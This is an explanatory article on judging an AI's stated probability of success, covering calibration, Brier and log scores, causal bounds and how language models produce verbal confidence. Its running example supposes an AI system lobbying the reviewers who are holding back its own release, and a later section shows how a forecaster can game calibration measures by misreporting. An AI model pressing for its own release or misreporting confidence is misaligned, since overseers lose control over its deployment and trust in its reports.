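# How far to trust an AI's stated probability of success

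## What a stated chance of success claims

When a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, proposes a plan to repair a program or win over a customer, it can also say that the plan has a 60% or a 90% chance of working. A stated probability is how likely a system says an outcome is, in words or digits. Research papers call it verbalised confidence. It matters most for agents, language models that act over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor, because someone often has to decide whether to let an agent go ahead before anyone can see the result.

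Suppose a developer has built an AI system, and some people inside or outside the company are holding back its wider release. The system plans to intervene, perhaps by writing to the reviewers, and states that there is a 78% chance that its actions will hasten release. It is hard to determine what would make that statement true, mostly because of its wording rather than the number.

### The event, the deadline and the comparison

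Nobody can score the 78% claim as it stands. "Release" might mean that paying customers get access, that a few hundred more testers do, or that the developer publishes the model for anyone to download. Two honest judges could therefore disagree about whether release had happened. Without a deadline, the claim can also hardly be proved wrong, because an unreleased system might still be released later.

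"Hasten" also needs a point of comparison. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, wrote that "the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause", which here is whatever the system would have done instead. Suppose release within 90 days has a 78% chance if the system writes its letter, 74% if it stays silent, and 85% if it only answers the reviewers' open questions. The letter then raises the chance compared with silence but lowers it compared with answering the questions. A version of the claim that someone could score is that there is a 78% chance that paying customers will get access within 90 days if the system sends this letter today, and a 74% chance if it sends nothing.

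### What the percentage adds

Even in that form, one outcome is weak evidence about a forecast, and it can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. If the system sends the letter and release follows within the 90 days, the result favours a forecast of 78% over one of 50%, but only by odds of 78 to 50. If release does not follow, the result favours the 50% forecast by 50 to 22. Events with a 22% chance happen more than one time in five, so neither result should shock anyone who believed the 78%.

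The test has to cover many forecasts, and it measures calibration. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Dawid called a forecaster well calibrated if, for example, the events to which he gives a 30% chance occur 30% of the time in the long run. In our example, about 78 of every 100 things to which the system gives a 78% chance should happen.

Calibration is easier to achieve than it sounds. An agent that completes five of ten tasks and gives every task a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help the user tell which tasks to worry about. That takes discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to the tasks that succeed than to the tasks that fail. An agent that gives 90% to each of the five successes and 80% to each of the five failures discriminates perfectly, so a user could sort the tasks correctly by its estimates. But the estimates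 are far too high, averaging 85% against a success rate of 50%. The 35-point difference is the agent's overconfidence, the mean stated probability of success minus the actual success rate.

Real gaps can be wider. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports agents that predicted 77% success but succeeded on 22% of their tasks, a gap of 55 points. In the same study, different methods helped discrimination and calibration. Asking agents before they began work tended to give better discrimination than a standard review afterwards, though the differences were not always significant. Telling the agent to look for bugs gave the best calibration.

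### Which cases count

A frequency needs a set of cases to be a frequency in. The base rate of an outcome is how often it occurs across a set of comparable cases, and the reference class is that set. If a developer had held back 50 earlier models and released 30 of them within 90 days, the base rate of release would be 60% and the 50 models would be the reference class. (These figures are made up; the real record of release decisions matters when it comes to correcting a forecast.)

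It is rarely obvious which reference class to use. The held-back system belongs to several: all AI models whose release was delayed, those this developer delayed, those delayed over safety worries, and those that tried to influence the decision themselves. Each class may have a different base rate. The last class is the most similar to the case at hand but may contain almost no cases. Broader classes contain more cases, but less similar ones, and no finite amount of data can determine the right trade-off by itself.

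The same difficulty affects calibration, where it is easier to overlook. The forum essay *What is calibration?* points out that how well calibrated a forecaster is depends on which propositions are counted. Suppose a system has said "78%" a hundred times and been right 78 times. Ninety of those forecasts were about software repairs, and 75 of the repairs worked. The other ten were about decisions by people, and three came out as forecast. The system is perfectly calibrated overall, but it should have said 83% for the repairs and 30% for the decisions. If it now gives an early release a 78% chance, its overall score is no reason to trust that figure.

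Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, makes the general argument about the risk scores that algorithms assign to people. Writers on fairness often hold that if a score is calibrated within each group, such as each racial group, it "means the same thing" for every individual. Hu replies that every individual belongs to many groups, and calibration within one of them does not determine what the score means for that person. Only a perfect predictor could be calibrated within every group, because the cases that any other forecaster got wrong form a group in which its scores are off. Nobody could pick out that artificial group in advance, but the argument does not depend on it, since any user would recognise groups such as repairs and human decisions beforehand.

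Calling 78% a degree of belief, a fact about the system's own confidence, largely fails to avoid the need for a reference class. Hu reports that the philosopher Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), argues that the problem affects every theory of probability that aims to tell people what to believe. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) makes the same point about medical risk. It argues, against Jonathan Fuller's account of what a doctor means by one patient's chance of a stroke, that reading the figure as a belief leaves open which objective considerations ought to constrain that belief. A mere feeling of 78% gives a listener no reason to share it, but a record of similar cases does, and the listener can then ask which cases those were and argue about whether they are similar.

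### "Hasten" as a causal claim

The event considered so far is release. The 78% claim is stronger, because it is that the system's actions will make release happen sooner. This involves comparing when release would happen if the system acts with when it would happen if the system does not.

In the scorable version, release within 90 days has probability 78% if the system acts and 74% if it does not, so the action raises the chance of release by 4 points. The probability that release comes within 90 days with the action and would not have come without it is called the probability of necessity and sufficiency. Tian and Pearl (2013), building on definitions that Pearl gave in 1999, show in *Probabilities of Causation* that the two figures alone give only a range for this probability.

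The range follows from simple accounting. Every possible case falls into one of four groups, with shares in per cent:

- *a*: release comes by the deadline whether or not the system acts
- *b*: release comes only if the system acts
- *c*: release comes only if the system does not act
- *d*: release does not come either way

If the system acts, release comes in groups *a* and *b*, so *a* + *b* = 78. If it does not act, release comes in groups *a* and *c*, so *a* + *c* = 74. Subtracting one equation from the other gives *b* − *c* = 4, or *b* = 4 + *c*. Since *c* cannot be negative, *b* is at least 4. For the upper limit, look at the cases where release fails to come without the action. They make up 100 − 74 = 26%, and they consist of *b* and *d*, so *b* cannot exceed 26. (It cannot exceed 78 either, but that limit does no work here.) Writing *p*₁ for the chance of release with the action and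 *p*₀ for the chance without it, the general rule is

max(0, *p*₁ − *p*₀) ≤ *b* ≤ min(*p*₁, 1 − *p*₀).

The probability that the action makes the difference therefore lies between 4% and 26%. Nobody can narrow the range without assuming something more, because both ends are possible:

| Share of cases (%) | Action never prevents release | The two outcomes are independent | Action backfires as often as the figures allow |
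|---|---|---|---|
| *a*: release either way | 74 | 57.7 | 52 |
| *b*: release only with the action | 4 | 20.3 | 26 |
| *c*: release only without the action | 0 | 16.3 | 22 |
| *d*: no release either way | 22 | 5.7 | 0 |

Every column is consistent with the same 78% and 74%. The 4% column assumes that the action never prevents a release that would otherwise have come, an assumption Tian and Pearl call monotonicity. That may be reasonable for a drug with no side effects. It is much less reasonable for an AI system that presses for its own release, since the attempt might alarm the people who have to agree. In the other columns, because *b* = 4 + *c*, each extra point of probability that the action made the difference adds a point to the probability that it prevented a timely release. At 26%, the action prevents a timely release in 22 cases out of 100.

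The causal reading of 78% can be right only if the chance of release is at most 22% without the action and at least 78% with it. Otherwise, the upper limit on *b* is below 78%. A system that claims 78% in this sense is therefore also claiming that its release is unlikely unless it steps in. A quick check is to ask the system for the chance of release if it does nothing. If it answers 74%, it has contradicted itself or meant something else by the 78%.

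It has quite possibly reported the chance of release and attached the word "hasten" to that number. There is some evidence that language models sometimes miss the difference between an outcome happening and an action causing it. In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) gave three models 1,000 lists of 20 to 100 patients each, in which recovery was just as frequent without a treatment as with it. They asked how effective the treatment was, from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective). The right answer was 0, but the average answers were about 76 for GPT-4o-Mini, 41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These models date from 2024, and the rating was not a probability. The researchers add that models may avoid the ends of a scale, which would push every answer above 0. Still, the models credited the treatment with an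 effect that the data didn't show. They may have put the recovery rate in place of the effect, which is a natural guess but not something the result establishes.

The 78% could also be a more modest claim, the system's estimate of the chance that its action helps at all, however little. That could be consistent with a gain of 4 points, but it would be a poor reason to let the system act.

An action that moves release from day 80 to day 60 has hastened it in the ordinary sense, but the case falls in group *a* because release beats the 90-day deadline either way. If any earlier date counts as hastening, the 26% ceiling no longer applies. A letter could bring every release forward by one day and still raise the 90-day figure only from 74% to 78%. *High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment* (Ruiz and Madrid Padilla, 2022) handles such cases with a threshold,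 δ. A person benefits from a treatment if the outcome with it beats the outcome without it by more than δ. For release dates, the system would have to say whether "hasten" means by more than a day or by more than a month. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (Shu and Li, 2026) proves formulas for the tightest possible limits when outcomes fall into several bands, such as release within 30 days, within 90 days, or later.

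### Only one history happens

If the system sends its letter, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Holland called this inability to observe both outcomes for the same case the fundamental problem of causal inference. People get around it every day by assuming that nothing would have changed if they hadn't acted. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on concludes that the switch did it, but Holland notes that this conclusion would seem less certain if the light had been going on and off by itself. Release decisions are more like the light that changes by itself, because reviewers change their minds for reasons unrelated to the letter.

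So a release that comes after the letter shows little about whether the letter caused it. Tian and Pearl also give limits for the chance that a release that followed the action would not have come without it. If nothing else influences both the decision to act and the release, these are the earlier limits divided by 78%, or about 5% to 33%. Even at 33%, the release would more likely than not have come anyway.

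Holland's remedy is to estimate an average effect over many cases, rather than the effect in a single case, by comparing cases in which the system acted with cases in which it did not. The result depends heavily on how cases end up in each group. Suppose that the letter has no effect, and that the chance of release is 90% in 50 of 100 cases and 30% in the other 50. The system tends to write when release looks likely, so it writes in 40 of the 90% cases and 10 of the 30% cases. Release then follows in 39 of the 50 cases with a letter (78%) and 21 of the 50 without one (42%), so the letter appears to add 36 percentage points even though it has no effect. If a coin toss had decided when to write, each group would have held about 25 cases of each kind, and both would have had a release rate near 60%.

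With random assignment and enough cases, someone could check the 78%, the 74% and the 4-point gap between them, but not how often the action made the difference. Ruiz and Madrid Padilla stress that even a randomised experiment cannot determine that frequency, because no case is ever in both groups, and that the data give only limits like those derived above.

The method also assumes that acting in one case does not affect the others. This assumption is often reasonable for patients who take a pill. But a developer that has received one such letter will read the next one differently, so repeated attempts by the same system on the same reviewers are closer to one long case than to many separate ones.

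## How calibration is measured

To check whether a system's stated 78% chance of success is reliable, evaluators collect its forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes and later record whether each event happened. They then group these past forecasts by stated probability and compare each group's stated probability with how often the events in that group happened.

Suppose a system gives each of 100 of its own plans a 78% chance of working, and 35 of them work. The gap between its forecasts and its success rate is 43 points. Kaddour and colleagues found a larger gap, 55 points, in real agents.

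### Collecting and resolving the forecasts

A calibration record can mislead if cases are removed once their outcomes are known. Suppose a system gives each of 100 tasks a 78% chance of success, and 35 succeed. If the developer then dropped 55 of the 65 failures, the record would show 35 successes in 45 cases, or 78%, and the system would look perfectly calibrated. Every forecast therefore has to be recorded in advance, along with the event, the deadline and the person who will judge the outcome.

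Checking forecasts before their deadlines have passed can distort the measured success rate. Suppose every forecast gives the probability of a release within 90 days, and somebody checks the record on day 30. Releases that have already happened count as successes, but nothing can count as a failure until day 90. The success rate among the resolved cases is therefore 100%, whatever probabilities the system gave. Waiting until every deadline in the batch has passed avoids this error.

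Some forecasts can never be checked. If the system sends its letter, nobody will learn whether its 74% for staying silent was accurate. A record like this therefore measures calibration only on the plans a system carries out, and the system may be better or worse calibrated on the plans it rejects.

### The reliability diagram and expected calibration error

*A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* describes how psychologists group forecasts to measure calibration. A bridge player, for example, forecasts her chance of winning each hand. The psychologists sort her forecasts into ten bins, from 0–10% up to 90–100%, and work out how often she won in each bin. They then plot those frequencies against the midpoints of the bins. If the points lie close to the 45-degree line, she is calibrated.

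This plot is a reliability diagram. A point below the diagonal means that events happened less often than the forecaster predicted. The system in our example has a single point, at 78% on the horizontal axis and 35% on the vertical axis, which is 43 percentage points below the diagonal.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) points out that the basic diagram does not show how many forecasts each point stands for. A point based on two forecasts looks the same as one based on two hundred. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a study of language models, deals with this by drawing two histograms of the confidence levels under the curve, one for correct answers and one for incorrect ones.

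Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. For each bin, take the absolute gap between the mean stated probability and the success rate. Then average the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the forecasts:

ECE = Σₖ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × |*o*ₖ − *f*ₖ|

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *n*ₖ is the number in bin *k*, *f*ₖ is their mean stated probability and *o*ₖ is their success rate. Our system uses one bin, so its ECE is |0.35 − 0.78| = 0.43.

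In this example the ECE equals the system's overconfidence, but the two can differ. Suppose another system's stated probability of success is 90% on half its tasks, and it succeeds on 70% of them. On the other half, its stated probability is 30% and it succeeds on 50%. Its mean stated probability and its success rate are both 60%, so its overconfidence is zero. Its ECE is 0.20, because ECE averages absolute errors, which keeps overconfidence in one bin from cancelling underconfidence in the other.

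Guo and colleagues used expected calibration error (ECE) to compare image classifiers and found that a more accurate model can be less well calibrated. In an older five-layer network, average confidence closely matched accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

According to Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, ECE also limits how much a person can lose by taking the stated probabilities at face value. If a decision's payoffs run from 0 to 1, that person loses on average at most twice the ECE, compared with the best use of the same forecasts.

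### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. When our system forecasts a 78% chance of success, a success scores (1 − 0.78)² = 0.048 and a failure scores 0.78² = 0.608. With 35% successes, the average is 0.412. A constant forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, and one of 35% would have scored 0.228.

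A short calculation shows where these numbers come from. If a forecaster always says *f* and the event happens with frequency *q*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *q*)*f*² = (*f* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term does not depend on the forecast. In our example it is 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.228, the lowest possible score for a forecaster who gives every case the same probability. The other term, the squared gap, is 0.43² = 0.185, the amount by which the system's score exceeds that minimum.

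The equation also shows that the expected score is lowest when *f* equals *q*, so a forecaster who believes 35% does best by saying 35%. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. The property holds only if the forecast does not change the outcome.

When forecasts vary from case to case, the score has a third part. The meteorologist Murphy set out the split in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). With *ō* for the overall success rate, and with the forecasts grouped so that each group contains only one stated value, it is

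Brier score = Σₖ (*n*ₖ / *N*)(*f*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² − Σₖ (*n*ₖ / *N*)(*o*ₖ − *ō*)² + *ō*(1 − *ō*).

The three terms are reliability, resolution and uncertainty, in that order. Reliability is the average squared calibration gap, so a low value is good, despite the name. Resolution measures how far the groups' success rates are from the overall rate, and higher resolution lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on how often the event happens.

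Our system has a reliability term of 0.185, a resolution of zero and an uncertainty of 0.228. Suppose a second system also succeeds on 35 of 100 tasks. It assigns a 60% chance of success to 50 tasks, of which 30 succeed, and a 10% chance to the other 50, of which 5 succeed. Its reliability term is zero because each stated probability matches the group's success rate. Its resolution is 0.25² = 0.063 because each group's success rate is 25 percentage points from the overall 35%. Its Brier score is therefore 0.228 − 0.063 = 0.165.

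The uncertainty term depends on how often the tasks succeed, which is a reason not to compare Brier scores across different sets of tasks. If 95% of tasks succeed, a system that says 95% every time scores 0.048. A score of 0.10 would be bad on those tasks but excellent on ours.

### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score is also proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more. It is −ln *f* if the event happens and −ln(1 − *f*) if it does not, with lower scores being better. Our system's average is 1.071, compared with 0.693 for saying 50% every time and 0.647 for saying 35% every time.

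The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most near 0% and 100%. If a system forecasts a 90% chance of success and fails, the penalty is 0.81 on the Brier score and 2.30 on the logarithmic score. If it forecasts 99.9% and fails, the Brier penalty rises only to 0.998, but the logarithmic penalty triples to 6.91. A single failure after a forecast of 100% makes the logarithmic score infinite. The logarithmic score therefore suits tasks where false certainty is dangerous, but one overconfident forecast can dominate the average over a long record.

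### Telling cases apart

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means the forecasts separate successes from failures perfectly, and 0.5 is what guessing would achieve. Neither ECE nor overconfidence measures discrimination.

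The system that gives 60% or 10% has 35 successes and 65 failures, which form 2,275 pairs of one success and one failure. The success had the higher probability in 1,350 pairs, and the two were tied in 825. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (1,350 + 412.5) / 2,275, or about 0.77. A system that gives 78% every time produces only ties, so its AUROC is 0.5.

AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts. Suppose a third system sorts the tasks into the same two groups as the second, but forecasts 95% and 80% instead of 60% and 10%. Like every system in the table, it succeeds on 35% of its tasks, so its forecasts are far too high, but its AUROC is still 0.77.

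| Stated probabilities | ECE | Brier score | Logarithmic score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78% every time | 0.430 | 0.412 | 1.071 | 0.50 |
| 50% every time | 0.150 | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 35% every time | 0 | 0.228 | 0.647 | 0.50 |
| 60% or 10% | 0 | 0.165 | 0.499 | 0.77 |
| 95% or 80% | 0.525 | 0.471 | 1.350 | 0.77 |

The system that says 35% every time is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless for choosing between tasks, like the agent that gave every task a 50% chance. Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, give an example in which it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% on the rainy days and 0% on the dry ones, and the other says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25.

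The system in the last row of the table has the worst Brier score, but it may be more useful than the system in the first row. Zhu and Ebert, writing about weather forecasts, note that statistical correction can always repair reliability but cannot improve resolution. Someone with a good record of the last system's past predictions and their outcomes could read its 95% as 60% and its 80% as 10%, which would lower its Brier score to 0.165. The same correction would turn the first system's 78% into 35% but would lower its score only to 0.228.

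### How many resolved cases it takes

Even if a system's 78% forecasts really do come true 78% of the time, a system with a lower true rate could have produced the same record by chance. The number of cases needed to rule out a lower rate depends on how far below 78% it is.

NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a handbook page from the US standards agency, gives a formula for this. Let *t* be the true rate and *r* the lower rate to rule out. A one-sided 5% test has at most a 5% chance of passing a system whose true rate is only *r*. A power of 80% means that a system whose true rate is *t* has an 80% chance of passing. The number of cases is then

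*n* ≥ [ (1.645 √(*r*(1 − *r*)) + 0.842 √(*t*(1 − *t*))) / (*t* − *r*) ]².

For *t* = 0.78 and *r* = 0.50, the numerator is 0.823 + 0.349 = 1.171. Dividing by 0.28 gives 4.18, and squaring that gives 17.5, which rounds up to 18 cases. The formula is an approximation, and NIST adds 1/(*t* − *r*) as a correction for small samples.

| Lower rate to rule out | Resolved cases | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
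| 50% | 18 | 22 |
| 60% | 42 | 47 |
| 70% | 190 | 203 |

The system passes if at least 13 of its 18 forecasts come true. An exact calculation gives a system with a true rate of 50% a 4.8% chance of passing, and a system with a true rate of 78% an 81% chance.

Large errors take fewer cases to detect. Seven are enough for the system whose stated probability is 78% but which succeeds 35% of the time. If 78% were right, three or fewer successes in seven would occur only 4.6% of the time, compared with 80% of the time at a success rate of 35%. A developer could therefore detect gross overconfidence in a week of small tasks, but might need years of release decisions to tell 78% from 70%.

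These counts apply to one stated probability. A system that spreads its forecasts over ten bins would need a similar number in each. The counts also assume that cases are independent, so several letters to the same reviewers provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases.

If an AI has made no forecasts of a given kind with known outcomes, its record cannot show that a 78% forecast of that kind is calibrated, because any success rate from 0% to 100% fits an empty record. Its probabilities can still be checked for consistency, for instance whether the chances of success and failure add up to 100%. But 78% and 22% are consistent even if every attempt given a 78% chance of success fails. A good record on software repairs does not show that the AI is calibrated about people's decisions either, since it may be much worse at predicting them.

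The first few cases provide little evidence. By the same 5% standard, one success rules out only true success rates below 5%. If there are no failures, it takes five successes to rule out a true rate of 50%.

### What the bins can hide

The choice of bins can greatly change a reliability diagram. In *Calibrate* (2022), going from 8 bins to 10 considerably changed the diagram for a program trained on breast-cancer data.

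Expected calibration error (ECE) can hide large errors because opposite errors cancel when they fall in the same bin. Suppose a system gives 50 tasks a 71% chance of success and 48 of them succeed, then gives another 50 tasks a 79% chance and only 27 succeed. The tasks with the higher forecasts failed more often. With ten equal bins, all 100 forecasts fall between 70% and 80%. The mean forecast and the success rate are both 75%, so the ECE is zero. Bins half as wide would separate the two groups and show a 25-point gap in each.

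Gopalan and Hu describe an extreme case in which half the events always happen and the other half never do. The forecaster gives the first half a chance of, say, 50.1% and the second half 49.9%. If the forecasts are sorted into an odd number of equal-width bins, both values fall in the middle bin and the ECE is zero, but with an even number, a bin boundary separates them and the ECE is almost 0.5.

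Removing the bins does not solve the problem. If the forecaster moved each forecast by a tenth of a percentage point, to exactly 50%, the forecasts would be calibrated and the unbinned ECE would drop from 0.499 to zero. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) uses this kind of jump to argue that ECE is a poor measure of how far a forecaster is from calibration.

ECE also depends on sample size. Even a perfectly calibrated system will have gaps in its bins by chance, and because ECE uses their absolute values, they don't cancel out. If such a system makes 100 forecasts spread evenly over ten bins, its ECE will average about 0.10. With 10,000 forecasts, it will average about 0.01. An ECE of 0.10 from a small test may therefore be due to chance alone, and comparing it with an ECE from a large test is misleading.

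Small groups also distort Murphy's split, but they make the forecaster look better. If every forecast is a different number, each group holds one case, with a success rate of 0% or 100%. The resolution term then equals the uncertainty term, which suggests that correcting the forecasts could bring the Brier score down to zero. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that estimates from finite records generally understate the Brier score that would remain after correction.

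Smoothing avoids the sharp boundaries between bins. To estimate the success rate at a stated probability of 78%, a smoothed diagram gives nearly full weight to forecasts of 77% and 79% and very little to a forecast of 60%. Someone has to choose the width of the smoothing, unless the method sets it automatically. *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) bases the width on the measured error, so the user doesn't have to choose it. In one of the paper's illustrations, ordinary ECE with 15 bins was 0.161 and the smoothed version was 0.138 ± 0.016. *Trained on Tokens* uses the same software, but with a fixed width of 5 percentage points.

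The smooth calibration error in Gopalan and Hu's survey gives each forecast *f* a weight *w*(*f*) between −1 and 1, multiplies the weight by the outcome minus the forecast, and averages over all cases. The error is the largest absolute average that any permitted choice of weights can produce. If all weights in that range are allowed, the result is the ordinary ECE. The smooth version allows only weights that differ by no more than the forecasts do, so 49.9% and 50.1% must have almost equal weights. Their errors then nearly cancel, and the result is about 0.0005 instead of 0.499. For the system that forecasts 78% every time, the smooth calibration error is still 0.43.

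It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram et al., 2024) compared binned ECE with a smoothed version on trained image classifiers and found that the two stayed close. Those experiments were preliminary, and image classifiers produce many different confidence levels on large test sets, so the result may not apply to an agent that only says 70%, 80% or 90% on a few dozen tasks. For such an agent, it makes sense to group the tasks by stated probability and report the number in each group.

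### Calibration without knowledge

A forecaster can be calibrated in the long run while knowing nothing about the events. Foster and Vohra proved this in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) by treating forecasting as a game against an opponent who chooses the outcomes.

If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, the opponent can work out each forecast in advance, make the event happen whenever the forecast is below 50%, and prevent it otherwise. This makes every forecast wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

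If the forecaster can pick numbers at random, the opponent knows the odds but not which number will come up. One method uses whole percentages and keeps a running record for each. If some percentage has matched its frequency so far, the forecaster uses it again. Otherwise, there must be two neighbours, say 40% and 41%, such that events have followed the 40% forecasts too often and the 41% forecasts too rarely. The forecaster chooses between them at random. If the event happens, it improves the record of 41% if that was the forecast, or worsens the record of 40% if that was, and the effects are reversed if it does not happen. With the right odds, the expected harm and benefit nearly cancel whatever the opponent does, and the long-run gaps between forecasts and frequencies shrink to about one percentage point.

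A forecaster can become well calibrated over a long series using only its own record, so good calibration does not prove insight. A large gap between stated probabilities and actual success rates is still evidence of a fault. Adding more calibration tests does not help much. *Any Inspection is Manipulable* shows that a forecaster who knows the list of tests in advance can pass them all, even if the list is infinite, as long as the tests can be numbered.

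Foster and Hart conclude that anyone looking for expertise should use the Brier score. They split it into a calibration part, which a forecaster can always make arbitrarily small, and a refinement part, which is Murphy's uncertainty minus his resolution. To lower the refinement part, the forecaster has to separate cases that will succeed from cases that will fail, and its past record can't in general replace knowledge of those cases.

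### Measures that reward honest forecasts

A proper score favours honest forecasts, but most calibration measures do not. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) shows how a forecaster can exploit this. Suppose events come in threes: a coin toss, then an event that never happens, then an event that always happens. An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. The coin rarely lands heads exactly half the time, so this forecaster usually has a small calibration error.

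A dishonest forecaster can reach a calibration error of exactly zero. Suppose it gives a coin toss a 50% chance of heads. If the toss comes up heads, it next gives a 50% chance to an event it knows is impossible, and if tails, to one it knows is certain. Exactly half of its 50% forecasts then come true, because it gave false answers to questions it could have answered perfectly. An agent could do the same by giving an easy task a 50% chance after too many of its earlier 50% forecasts had failed.

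They fix this by calculating the smooth calibration error on a random selection of the forecasts. Since the forecaster does not know which of its errors will count, it gains much less by offsetting one error with another, and honest forecasting comes within a constant factor of the best possible result. However, *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) shows that this measure cannot also guarantee that people who act on low-error forecasts will lose little.

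The incentive to misreport exists even when the forecaster submits all its numbers at once. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, consider events whose true chances are spread between one third and two thirds. If the forecaster states each chance exactly, almost every number is different, so the unbinned ECE compares each one with a single outcome of 0 or 1, and the error is at least one third. A forecaster who says 50% throughout has an error close to zero. A developer who trained a system to minimise ECE could therefore unintentionally produce one that repeats the base rate.

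Hartline and colleagues propose a measure that removes this incentive:

1. Pick a cut-off at random between 0 and 1, and divide the forecasts into those below it and the rest.
2. In each group, add up the differences between forecast and outcome, and square the total.
3. Add the two squares and divide by the square of the number of forecasts.
4. Average the result over all possible cut-offs.

If a system says 78% every time, all its forecasts fall on the same side of any cut-off. If 35 of 100 forecasts end in success, the total difference between predicted and actual successes is 78 − 35 = 43, and the measure is 43² / 100² = 0.185, the same as Murphy's reliability term. The measure is truthful because its expected value has two parts, one that is zero for honest forecasts and one that the forecasts cannot affect.

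This works only when the forecaster gets no feedback between forecasts. Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, prove that when outcomes arrive one at a time, no measure can both be perfectly truthful and separate calibrated from miscalibrated forecasters in large samples. Suppose ten fair coin tosses all come up tails, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance, and ten certain events follow. A forecaster who gave heads a 50% chance on each toss can look perfectly calibrated by giving the certain events 50% too, because ten of the twenty predicted events then happen. They also construct measures under which the possible gain from such misreporting shrinks almost exponentially as the series grows.

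## How a language model arrives at a stated probability

Proper scoring rules reward forecasters for reporting what they believe, but a language model has no single belief to report. Several quantities in and around the model could count as its estimate of success, and they often differ. The probability the model states, such as 78%, may not match any of them.

### Four routes to a number

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token it could write next, and software picks one, often at random in proportion to those probabilities. Someone who can see these probabilities can ask the model whether paying customers will get access to the held-back system within 90 days, offer the options (A) yes and (B) no, and read off the probability of "A". If that is 78%, the model would answer "A" in about 78 of 100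 attempts.

A token probability measures how likely the model is to give a particular answer. It equals the chance that the answer is right only if training has made the two match. Token probabilities are also harder to use for longer answers, because the probability is split among many wordings of the same claim. Many companies do not disclose them at all.

A user without access can ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers. *CaliDist* (2026) compares several versions of this method, each with 15 runs per question. In the simplest, confidence is the share of runs that gave the most common answer, so 12 "yes" answers out of 15 would give 80%. Repeated sampling estimates the same kind of tendency from the answers alone, but takes 15 runs instead of one. It also works when the model reasons at length before answering, since the reasoning can differ from run to run.

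A third method is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the model's activations which of its answers are right. Activations are the numbers the model computes internally while processing text. Researchers record them on questions with known answers and fit the probe to that data. A probe can do better than the model's own statements, but what it learns depends on the questions used to fit it.

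The simplest method is to ask the model for a percentage, which is how the 78% claim would come about. The model produces "78" the same way it produces any other text. It might give "78" a probability of 10% as the next token, and give "75", "80" and "85" slightly lower probabilities. Nothing in that process forces the written number to equal the token probability of "yes" or the share of "yes" answers in repeated runs. The differences are also hard to measure. Kim and Kang (2026) warn in *Asking Is Not Enough* that comparisons between token probabilities and written confidence depend on measurement choices that researchers rarely spell out.

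### What the written number reflects

A language model's stated probability may partly imitate the way people talk about confidence. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) suggested this possibility after finding that models mostly gave multiples of five between 80% and 100%.

Newer models still favour a few values. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) collected ratings from 0 to 100 from six models, and each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered exactly 100 in 68.4% of cases, and GPT-5.2 answered 95 in 42.1%. The entropy of the ratings, a measure of how evenly a model spreads them, ranged from 0.95 to 1.88 bits. A model that used two values equally often would score 1 bit, and one that used four would score 2. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé found that Qwen3-32B used only eight different values on one dataset, and that more than half of its ratings were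 exactly 95% (*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*).

By these standards, 78% is an unusual answer. A model can write 78 as easily as 80, so the last digit doesn't show that it calculated the figure. A more common problem is that a model gives almost everything the same high number. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) argues that such ratings are invalid as a measurement, not just badly calibrated, because they no longer rank the cases.

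Still, there is good evidence that the written number draws on something inside the model. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 27B, a model made by their employer, Google DeepMind. In one experiment, they replaced the activations at the line break after an answer with activations from a different question. When the replacement came from an answer the model had rated with low confidence, its rating of the original answer fell, although the text of the question and answer had not changed. Replacements from other high-confidence answers did not lower the rating in the same way. The model had apparently assessed its answer straight after giving it, before it had to write a rating. Token probabilities explained only part of the rating.

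That doesn't settle what the model is assessing. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered questions and rated their confidence. In a separate step, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". If the ratings estimated correctness, they should predict that choice only about as well as they predict which answers are right.

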